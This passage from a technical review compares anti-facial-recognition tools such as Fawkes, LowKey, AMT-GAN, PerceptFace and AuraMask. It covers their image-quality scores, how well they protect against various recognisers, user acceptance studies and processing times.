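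The face is also where viewers look. *Location Matters* (2026) describes a protection against image generators that maps where changes to a face are most conspicuous and discourages concentrating changes there. A tool against recognition has less freedom to do this because a recogniser receives little except the face.

### Why unknown models and processing raise the cost

The linear example from the section on access to the model gives a rough idea of what it costs not to know the operator's weights. There, a perturbation had to lower the similarity by 0.34. If the user's surrogate agrees with the operator's model on a share *p* of the signs, the budget needed is

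*ε* ≈ 2.3 / (2*p* − 1)

A user who has the operator's weights (*p* = 1) needs a perturbation budget of only 2.3 out of 255, which hardly anyone would see. If the user's surrogate agrees with the operator's model on 60% of the signs, the budget rises to 11.5, and at 55% it rises to 23. Processing the image increases the required budget further. For example, if resizing and compression remove half of the perturbation's effect, the user with 60% agreement needs 23 instead of 11.5.

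JPEG compression discards fine detail because viewers hardly miss it, so it removes the kind of change that is easiest to hide. A coarser pattern survives compression better, but Parlayıcı and colleagues found that it protects fewer pictures at the same strength. When they computed a uniform perturbation at a quarter of the resolution, keeping the budget at 16, protection fell from 60.1% to 41.3% on whole photographs and from 38.4% to 31.5% on aligned faces. The coarse pattern has fewer adjustable values, so it needs a larger budget to reach the same result.

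### Changes that pass for makeup

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Facial Privacy*, instead allowed extensive, visible changes and tried to make them look natural. In their method, AMT-GAN, a generator network copies the colours of the lips, eye shadow and skin from a reference portrait of somebody wearing makeup to the user's portrait. Training uses surrogate recognisers to move the output's embedding towards a chosen stranger's. It also teaches other networks to tell generated portraits from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic pictures.

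Ordinary makeup transfer also trains the generator to recover the original portrait from the made-up one, which keeps it from distorting the face. Hu and colleagues found that the adversarial pattern interfered with this recovery, so they added a network that removes the pattern first. Without this network, the results had false shadows and misplaced makeup. Users can choose the style, since the method's success against recognisers varied little across ten different makeup references.

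*CLIP2Protect* (Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar, 2023) replaced the reference portrait with a written description and used a collection of 40 makeup prompts in its experiments. It first finds the internal code from which an image generator can reproduce the user's face, and adjusts the generator to make the copy accurate. It then searches nearby codes for one that adds the described makeup and misleads the surrogates. Users have limited control over the makeup's position and colour, according to *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*.

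*DiffAM* (2024) uses one diffusion model to remove makeup and another to apply it. The first model removes the makeup from a reference portrait, and the difference between the two versions guides the second model more precisely than a text prompt can. Impersonating a new person requires retraining the model.

Other methods change the face without makeup. *DiffPrivate* (Le and Carlsson, 2025) has one mode that perturbs the picture and another that edits it. It prefers diffusion models to StyleGAN, an older generator, because they work in gradual steps and reproduced finer detail in its tests. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026) proposes changing the person's emotional expression, but this can change what other people infer from the photograph about the moment.

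### A diffusion method step by step

The method in *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* adds no makeup and sets no limit on how far any pixel may change. It uses the image generator Stable Diffusion as follows:

1. **Compress the photograph.** An encoder turns it into a latent code, a much smaller grid of numbers from which a decoder can rebuild the picture.
2. **Run the generator backwards.** The program looks for a slightly noisy code from which the generator would reproduce the photograph. It goes back only 3 of 20 steps, so the code still contains most of the picture.
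3. **Recover the detail.** The generator tends to return skin and hair that are too smooth. It has an input for a text prompt, which the program leaves empty. The program adjusts the numbers that represent this empty prompt until each step reproduces the original more closely.
4. **Change the identity.** The program keeps those numbers fixed and alters the noisy code *z* in 35 rounds. In each round it generates a picture *x*′ and adjusts *z* to reduce

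   0.003 × (1/*K*) Σₖ [1 − cos(*f*ₖ(*x*′), *f*ₖ(*v*))] + ‖*S*(*z*) − *S*(*z*₀)‖²

5. **Decode the result** into the picture that the user posts.

The first term shrinks as the picture's embedding approaches that of a target face *v* on the *K* surrogates. In the second term, *z*₀ is the unaltered code and *S* is a set of self-attention maps, which record how the generator relates the parts of the picture. Keeping these maps stable preserves the shape and position of the facial features. Without the second term, more pictures passed for the target, but they looked less natural.

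The third step also improves the protection, because the adjusted numbers make the generator keep more of the input's detail, including adversarial changes that it would otherwise remove.

The target can be an invented face, which avoids impersonating a real person. The researchers prefer to use a target rather than only push the embedding away from the user's, because pushing without a target can distort the face.

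### What the quality scores leave out

To compare these methods, their designers usually also report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a whole set of altered pictures with those of a set of real ones. A lower FID means that the altered set looks more natural. The table shows the Stable Diffusion paper's averages over two collections of portraits, with PSNR again converted to RMS. The success rates are for impersonation and have the defects described in the previous section, so they are only a rough guide to each method's strength.

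| Method | What it changes | Impersonation rate | RMS change | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | Fine noise | 50.1% | 5.6 | 0.921 | 38.7 |
| Adv-Makeup | Eye shadow only | 14.7% | 4.8 | 0.985 | 4.2 |
| AMT-GAN | Makeup from a reference | 52.8% | 27.0 | 0.787 | 34.4 |
| CLIP2Protect | Makeup from a text prompt | 64.9% | 27.5 | 0.603 | 37.1 |
| DiffAM | Makeup from a reference | 77.9% | 24.0 | 0.886 | 26.1 |
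| Stable Diffusion method | Details across the face | 79.2% | 10.5 | 0.839 | 15.3 |

The ranking of methods by image quality depends on the score used. TIP-IM changes the pixels far less than AMT-GAN and has a much better SSIM, but AMT-GAN has the better FID. DiffAM has a better SSIM than the Stable Diffusion method but a worse RMS and FID. Hu and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are unsuitable for makeup. In their tests, an ordinary makeup transfer program that does not mislead any recogniser had an SSIM of only 0.804, because well-applied lipstick lowers SSIM just as damage does. That program's FID was 27.7, better than AMT-GAN's, so AMT-GAN's adversarial pattern seems to make the pictures less natural.

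Adv-Makeup has the lowest impersonation rate of the six methods but the best RMS, SSIM and FID. Hu and colleagues still saw sharp edges around the eyes in its pictures. An average over the whole picture can hide such a fault. For example, if SSIM is 0.7 on the 5% of a picture around the eyes and 1 everywhere else, the average is 0.985, which is Adv-Makeup's score.

FID has a different weakness, because it never compares a picture with its own original. If a program replaced each person's picture with someone else's from the same collection, using each picture once, the set would be unchanged and the FID would be perfect.

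The averages also hide differences between groups of people. Hu and colleagues report that AMT-GAN produces better-looking and more effective pictures of women, which they attribute to its training photographs. *Machine Pareidolia* finds that makeup transfer looks unnatural especially on men and on people with darker skin. *Flux-Guard* (2026) adds that some makeup styles remain conspicuous and that such methods still transfer poorly to unknown recognisers. Getting more protection from these methods often requires more makeup or stronger makeup. *MASQUE* confines the makeup to regions that the user chooses.

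### Side by side, alone and among friends

Whether a change is imperceptible depends on what the viewer can compare the picture with. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all compare it with the original, as a person would with both on screen. This is the strictest test, and methods that reshape the face or apply makeup are bound to fail it. Viewers can rarely make this comparison, because the user posts only the altered copy.

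Viewers who see only that copy have to judge whether it looks like a normal photograph. A slightly wider nose or tasteful makeup can easily look normal, but speckle on a smooth cheek may not, since people know what skin looks like. Noise can therefore be more noticeable here than a change several times as large by RMS. Papers on new methods often call images from earlier methods noisy or unnatural. Hu and colleagues and the Stable Diffusion paper support such judgements with selected examples and scores, which cannot show how often an ordinary viewer would notice the changes.

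Friends compare the picture with their memory of the user. They may notice eye shadow on somebody who never wears it, yet have no trouble telling who it is. PerceptFace relies on this. Most tools limit the visible change and get as much protection as they can within that limit. PerceptFace's designers start from the protection:

maximise visual similarity to the original, with cos(new identity, original identity) < *τ*

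One network separates the features that identify the face from everything else, such as hair, pose and background. A second network is trained to alter the identity features so that the similarity to the original is low and the visible change is small. A generator then combines the altered features with the rest and puts the new face into the photograph.

PerceptFace changes a picture more than a cloak does. On one of the two collections tested, it had an SSIM of 0.826 and an LPIPS of 0.059, compared with 0.976 and 0.033 for the cloaking tool Fawkes at its middle setting. But four public recognisers failed to match 90.7% to 98.9% of PerceptFace's pictures to their originals, and Amazon's service and Face++ failed on at least 99%. For Fawkes, the failure rate was at most 19% on Amazon and 3% on Face++.

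To find out whether acquaintances would still recognise a person in an altered photograph, the researchers used celebrities as stand-ins for friends. Each of 30 participants saw 20 sets of nine photographs. In each set, three photographs showed the same celebrity, one of which had been altered with PerceptFace, and six showed other people. The participants had to pick out every photograph of the celebrity. They did not know the celebrity in 36 of the 600 answers. In 513 of the remaining 564, or 91%, they picked the altered photograph.

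A participant who picked three photographs at random would have included the correct one a third of the time, so 91% is good evidence that people can still recognise somebody after this treatment. But the test was lenient. Wrongly choosing other people's pictures did not count against an answer, and the researchers preferred frontal photographs that included the upper body, so hair, build and clothes could give the person away. They report no results for unaltered photographs, which would show how many of the 51 misses PerceptFace caused, or for photographs with the face blurred, which would show how much participants relied on the altered face. They also did not ask whether any photograph looked altered, so the test did not measure how visible the changes were.

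Fawkes did better than PerceptFace on every similarity score, yet when 30 participants chose among pictures from five tools, 64.5% of the answers favoured PerceptFace and 27.2% favoured Fawkes. The answers reflect both what people noticed and what they liked, but they are another sign that a smaller measured change doesn't necessarily look better.

Friends are also the viewers most likely to recognise the user, because, as the researchers note, people recognise familiar faces in poor pictures far better than unfamiliar ones. A stranger who has to find the user at a station from a profile picture alone depends more on the details PerceptFace alters. PerceptFace sometimes makes the nose much too large, which the researchers attribute to the low weight their penalty gives it. They advise against using the tool for selfies and portraits, where the face is the main subject and little else identifies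 the person.

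## What people will accept in their own photographs

Designers of protective tools generally assume that users will more readily accept less visible changes, so they limit the perturbation budget or a score such as LPIPS. But people who choose a black-and-white filter because it changes the picture may still reject a faint shadow on the upper lip.

Early users of Fawkes saw such shadows. The University of Chicago's 2020 announcement, *UChicago CS Researchers Create New Protection Against Facial Recognition*, described the tool as working "without noticeable changes visible to the human eye". But ABS-CBN News' *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition* (2020) describes noticeable changes in family photographs that a reporter had the makers cloak. The reporter looked ghoulish, a three-year-old daughter seemed to have grown facial hair, and the reporter's husband appeared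 to have a black eye.

The makers had used the most extreme setting, but they also pointed out that Fawkes usually picks someone of the opposite gender as the dissimilar target. "Women get mustaches, and guys get extra eyelashes or eye shadow," Ben Zhao, one of the researchers, told the reporter. Limiting the size of the change does not prevent this, since slightly darkening a few pixels is enough to create a moustache.

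### Would you upload this picture?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked people whether they would post pictures altered by Face-Off, which multiplies each perturbation by a factor *α*. In their first study, 167 people rated altered portraits and 163 rated pictures in which the face took up little space. Each person saw 20 pictures with *α* between 1.4 and 2.4. For each picture, they answered on a five-point scale whether they would have no problem uploading it to social media and whether they would upload it to prevent automatic tagging.

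Only 40% of participants were willing to upload at least one of the altered portraits. But most would have uploaded altered pictures with small faces at every perturbation strength except the highest. One participant could see no difference between the pictures and asked whether the study was a trick.

The participants then said whether they agreed with four statements about privacy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues classed those who agreed with all four, about three quarters of the participants, as privacy-conscious. This group was somewhat more willing than the rest to upload altered portraits.

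In the second study, participants uploaded a picture they chose to a website, which returned a copy altered at a random strength. The introduction to the study avoided mentioning privacy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report in the version published in 2021 that, among the 93 people whose answers counted, nearly all the privacy-conscious ones agreed to post the altered copy, however strong the alteration. The others were more reluctant when the changes were larger, although most still agreed or were neutral.

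The two groups had about 58 and 35 people, divided among several perturbation strengths, so each result is based on few answers. The privacy questions came after the altered picture, and people who had just agreed to post it may have felt some pressure to sound concerned about privacy. Because the researchers deleted the uploads without looking at them, they can only suspect that the faces were small, as in the more successful half of the first study.

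Many participants probably agreed to post pictures that would still have identified them. In a separate test with six celebrities and one of the same attack methods, the right person was among the three closest matches at *α* = 1.8 in 95% to 100% of cases on Face++ and Rekognition, and in 76% to 80% on Microsoft's service. Even at 3.4, well above anything in the first study, Face++ listed the right person about three times out of four. That test used a different surrogate, so the figures do not carry over exactly.

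### Fifteen people try Fawkes and LowKey

Logas, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *The Subversive AI Acceptance Scale (SAIA-8)*, got a much less favorable response. They interviewed 15 people for about an hour each. Each participant brought five personal photographs they had considered sharing but held back over privacy concerns. The participants applied Fawkes, LowKey, pixelation and an emoji sticker to one of these photographs and described the results to the researchers, who did not see the pictures.

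The researchers sorted the reactions into four themes, the first of which was aesthetics. Participants disliked odd colours and textures, especially where the face no longer matched the rest of the body. "My face is beet red for some reason," one said.

The second theme, identity modification, covers changes in who the person seems to be. Participants thought the tools made them look older, ill, less human or of a different gender. LowKey added a hint of a moustache to one participant, who had spent about 40 minutes on makeup to avoid exactly that. But a transgender woman who was transitioning liked both tools, because they softened her brow and reshaped her jaw in the way she wanted. She was the only one of the 15 participants who reacted positively and was willing to use the tools again.

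The third theme, shareability, is whether the altered picture still does what the user posted it for. Someone showing off the results of getting fit wants their own face in the picture. Participants also worried about questions from people they knew. The transgender woman, though enthusiastic, feared having to explain to family and friends why privacy mattered to her. An emoji over the face caused less trouble than one might expect, and one participant thought it did 80% of the job of a casual portrait.

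The last theme was scepticism of protection. At low strength, Fawkes seemed to have done nothing, so participants saw no reason to believe that it worked. One doubted the protection "because I can still see who the person is". Designers want the person to stay recognisable to human viewers, but to somebody without a technical background this looks like failure. Most participants preferred pixelation or emojis, whose effect they could understand by looking.

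People disliked the visible changes made by Fawkes and LowKey, but a weaker setting does not solve the problem because they also doubted that changes they could not see would work. Logas and colleagues conclude that imperceptibility is the wrong goal and suggest visible changes that users find attractive.

### From 106 statements to eight

An interview study is too slow to repeat for every new tool, so Logas and colleagues turned the reactions into a questionnaire. They wrote 106 candidate statements: 25 on aesthetics, 30 on identity, 19 on shareability and 32 on scepticism. They then reduced the list in four steps:

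1. Seventeen people who knew how to design surveys and 30 experienced survey takers commented on the wording. The researchers clarified some statements, added 16 opposites of existing ones and kept 53.
2. Sixty people rated altered pictures with these 53. The researchers dropped statements that drew much the same answer from everybody, which left 45. For example, no one agreed that they would like to use the filter even if it didn't protect their privacy.
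3. Fifty more people rated pictures with the 45. The researchers removed statements that largely duplicated others, with correlations above 0.7, and kept 21.
4. After 75 further people had answered, they removed five statements that fitted poorly into any group of related ones, and then eight that made the scale less consistent. This left the eight statements of the SAIA-8.

They measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. For *k* equally variable statements with an average correlation *r*, it is

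alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The 16 statements that remained partway through the last step had an alpha of 0.44, or an average correlation between statements of about 0.05. The final eight had an alpha of 0.87, or an average correlation of about 0.46. The researchers chose those eight using the same answers they used to calculate alpha, so it would probably be somewhat lower in a new group of people.

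Participants rate the eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover discomfort with the changes, looking less human, concern about one's looks, immediately noticeable changes, questions from family or friends, defeating the purpose of sharing, unwillingness to share publicly and using the filter only rarely. All eight are negative, so people who tend to agree with any statement they are given will seem to reject the filter.

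The final SAIA-8 includes none of the statements about scepticism. Logas and colleagues reasoned that trust in a tool depends on many things besides the picture, such as news reports and friends' opinions. A filter can therefore score well on the scale among people who don't believe it protects them.

Thirty people then used the finished scale to rate their own photographs, altered with LowKey or with Fawkes at its highest setting. The average answers ranged from 3.5 to 4.3, so on the whole they rejected the altered photographs. Their scores correlated most strongly (0.61) with a questionnaire on the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a face that is almost human, and only at 0.12 with one on privacy concerns.

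### Why the answers differ

That weak correlation may still be compatible with Face-Off's finding that privacy-conscious people tolerate more visible change, because with 30 participants the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.46. The interviews are harder to reconcile with Face-Off. The researchers had primed the 15 interviewees to think about privacy, and each was looking at a photograph the participant had withheld for privacy reasons. They should have resembled Face-Off's most willing group, yet nearly all disliked what Fawkes and LowKey did to the photographs.

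The choice of target may explain part of the difference. When people uploaded their own pictures, Face-Off aimed at somebody whose embedding was similar to theirs, whereas Fawkes aims at somebody whose embedding is dissimilar. A perturbation towards a similar face should be less likely to add a moustache or age the skin. LowKey has no target person, so the choice of target cannot explain the complaints about its colours.

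The questions also differed. One of Face-Off's statements assumed the benefit in its wording, which was about uploading a picture "to prevent automatic tagging of my face". The interviewees could question whether there was any benefit and compare the perturbations with pixelation and emojis. An hour of conversation also draws out more objections than a ten-minute survey. Face-Off's participants may well have seen little wrong with a small face and agreed.

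People most likely tolerate a mild perturbation of a small face when promised a benefit, but dislike a strong one on a portrait. Neither study tracked whether participants later posted anything.

### A network that imitates photo filters

Lagogiannis and colleagues, whose team includes three of the four researchers behind the SAIA-8, took up the suggestion to make visible changes attractive. Their AuraMask, from May 2026, trains a network to disrupt recognition while making a photograph look as if the user had put an Instagram filter on it.

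For each training picture *x*, ordinary software first produces the filtered version *i*(*x*), perhaps in black and white or with warmer colours. The network produces its own version *g*(*x*), and training adjusts it to

minimise |cos(*f*(*x*), *f*(*g*(*x*)))| + ½ [*Q*(*g*(*x*), *i*(*x*)) + *M*(*g*(*x*), *i*(*x*))]

The first term falls as the embedding of the altered picture approaches a right angle to that of the original. Many earlier programs minimise the similarity itself and so keep pushing towards −1. With a match threshold of 0.28, a similarity of 0 is already low enough, and anything beyond it risks spoiling the picture for no benefit. The absolute value makes the network stop there. (The published formula also subtracts a threshold, but subtracting a constant does not change what the network learns.)

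The other two terms compare the output with the ordinary filter's result rather than the original photograph. *Q* is the difference measured by TopIQ, a learned measure of image quality, and *M* is the average squared difference between pixel values. TopIQ is itself a neural network, so a pattern that misleads the recogniser can mislead it too. *M* guards against this because it compares pixels directly.

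Lagogiannis and colleagues trained 80 networks on photographs from Flickr, two for each of 40 Instagram filters. The single-target version disrupts only the ArcFace recogniser. The ensemble version also disrupts VGGFace, an older recogniser, and uses SSIM instead of the squared difference.

### What 630 participants preferred

The user study had two rounds of 315 people each. Each person saw an original photograph beside a copy described as filtered for privacy protection, and answered the SAIA-8. The copy was either unchanged or altered by Fawkes, LowKey or one of four single-target AuraMask filters, with about 45 people per condition in each round. The first round used random pictures from a set of 1,000, some of them blurred or dark, and the second used five clear, well-lit portraits.

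Moon, which turns the picture black and white, changed the photographs most according to the similarity score and was the most accepted of the protected versions. LowKey stayed closest to the originals and was among the least accepted. On a scale that spans 32 points, Moon scored 5.7 points higher than Fawkes in the first round and 8.7 higher in the second, a difference of roughly one step per statement. Moon led even though noticeable changes lower a filter's score on one of the eight statements.

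The other filters led less consistently. In the first round Nashville and Sutro, which change the colours, scored significantly higher than both older tools, but Dogpatch did not. With the five clear portraits, all four filters beat Fawkes, but only Moon scored significantly higher than LowKey.

Participants also viewed a grid of 14 versions and chose up to three favourites that they would feel comfortable using on their own photographs. A statistical model used these choices to estimate a "worth" *w* for each filter, where filter *a* beats filter *b* with probability *w*ₐ/(*w*ₐ + *w*_b). Moon had the highest worth, 4.21, so it would beat a filter with a worth of 1 about 81% of the time. Two other AuraMask filters, 1977 and Sierra, ranked near the bottom, so imitating an Instagram filter does not guarantee that people will like the result.

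Black and white may suit this purpose especially well because a perturbation cannot show up as a patch of the wrong colour. This removes the red faces and mismatched skin that Logas and colleagues' participants complained about. But the study had no ordinary black-and-white version for comparison, so it cannot show how much the protective pattern reduced Moon's appeal, or whether participants noticed the pattern at all.

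Two smaller studies suggest that the kind of visible change matters. *Machine Pareidolia* surveyed 25 people about which edits they would use on social networks, and most preferred alterations of 20% or less. The alternatives included makeup and changes to hair or facial features. In the preference study for *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, no participant chose the competing methods that generate a face people would take for somebody else's. A new nose may make a portrait useless to its owner, even though it changes far fewer pixels than Moon, which alters the colour of every pixel but leaves the person recognisable.

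### The filters people rated mostly fail on other recognisers

The table shows the share of altered pictures that still matched their originals in Lagogiannis and colleagues' test, so lower figures mean better protection.

| Tool | ArcFace | VGGFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| Fawkes, highest setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| Dogpatch, single-target | 0.6% | 99.6% | 95.6% |
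| Moon, single-target | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| Dogpatch, ensemble | 8.7% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Moon, ensemble | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

Single-target Dogpatch almost completely defeats ArcFace, the model it was trained on, but has practically no effect on VGGFace. Moon is little better. These filters would hardly protect a user who does not know the operator's model, and they are the only AuraMask filters that participants rated.

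The ensemble filters protect much better, including against FaceNet, which was not used in their training. But they distort the picture, altering the shape of the nose or leaving ghostly features around the person. Lagogiannis and colleagues assumed that users would object to this and left these filters out of the study. The assumption is reasonable given what the 15 interviewees said about their faces, but it means that the high acceptance was found only for filters that lack this broad protection.

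The researchers also ran a milder test on about 1,100 pairs of different photographs of the same person. Before any alteration, ArcFace matched 90.5% of the pairs and VGGFace matched 79.8%. The next table uses Sutro because the figures for Moon and Dogpatch in the paper's appendix differ from those in its main results.

| Tool, on one of two different photographs | ArcFace | VGGFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
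| LowKey | 12.2% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Fawkes, highest setting | 56.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |
| Sutro, single-target | 1.5% | 78.5% | 83.2% |
| Sutro, ensemble | 11.7% | 3.5% | 13.8% |

LowKey does as well as the ensemble filter on ArcFace and better on FaceNet. VGGFace performs almost as well against the single-target Sutro filter as it does on unprotected photographs. LowKey therefore remains a strong competitor on protection, and the filters that give AuraMask its advantage in acceptance are much weaker against unfamiliar models.

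The participants were also judging photographs of strangers. Lagogiannis and colleagues chose this design because the older tools take so long and because privacy-conscious people might refuse to upload a portrait, but they acknowledge that it may have biased the scores. People may be more likely to notice and mind a slightly altered jaw when it is their own. The interviews suggest that changes to identity matter most to the person pictured, so a study with strangers' photographs probably overstates acceptance.

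### When both photographs carry a filter

AuraMask's protection drops sharply when both pictures carry the same filter. With the ensemble versions of Dogpatch, Nashville and Sutro, ArcFace matched 94% to 97% of such pairs, slightly more than it matched without a filter. FaceNet matched 58% to 77%. AuraMask apparently shifts both photographs in much the same way, as OPOM's reusable masks do.

This matters to anyone who uses the same filter on two accounts. A professional profile and a pseudonymous one might be easy to link if the photographs on both use the Moon filter, even if neither profile matches a street photograph of the same person.

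The results of Lagogiannis and colleagues only partly support their suggestion to vary the filters. They tested six mixed pairs of ensemble filters. In the three that included Sutro, ArcFace matched 2% to 9% of the photographs. In the other three, which combined Dogpatch, Moon and Nashville, it matched 88% to 93%. Mixing single-target filters didn't help against ArcFace, which matched 84% to 89% of pairs whichever two filters they carried. Filters that look quite different to a person can therefore shift embeddings in nearly the same way, so an operator might need far fewer than 80 filtered copies of a picture to search for someone who uses AuraMask.

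### Waiting for the result

A user who likes the result may still give up if each picture takes too long. Face-Off's average time ranged from 6 to 373 seconds, depending on the attack and the surrogate, on a server with three graphics cards. Logas and colleagues warned of waits of up to 15 minutes for Fawkes or LowKey, and used ready-made pictures in most of their surveys partly because of these waits.

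These programs start a new search for every photograph, whereas AuraMask does that work once, during training. Its network then alters each picture in a single pass, without a recogniser. Lagogiannis and colleagues estimate that this takes one to three seconds, based on earlier work with similar networks, but they did not time the tools themselves.

The difference matters most to users who have to cloak every reference photograph. At two seconds each, an album of 200 photographs takes less than seven minutes. It takes three hours at the 54 seconds that Fawkes averaged on a graphics card in LowKey's tests, and more than two days at 15 minutes each. A website with faster hardware can shorten the wait, as Face-Off's did, but the user then has to send it the unaltered photographs.
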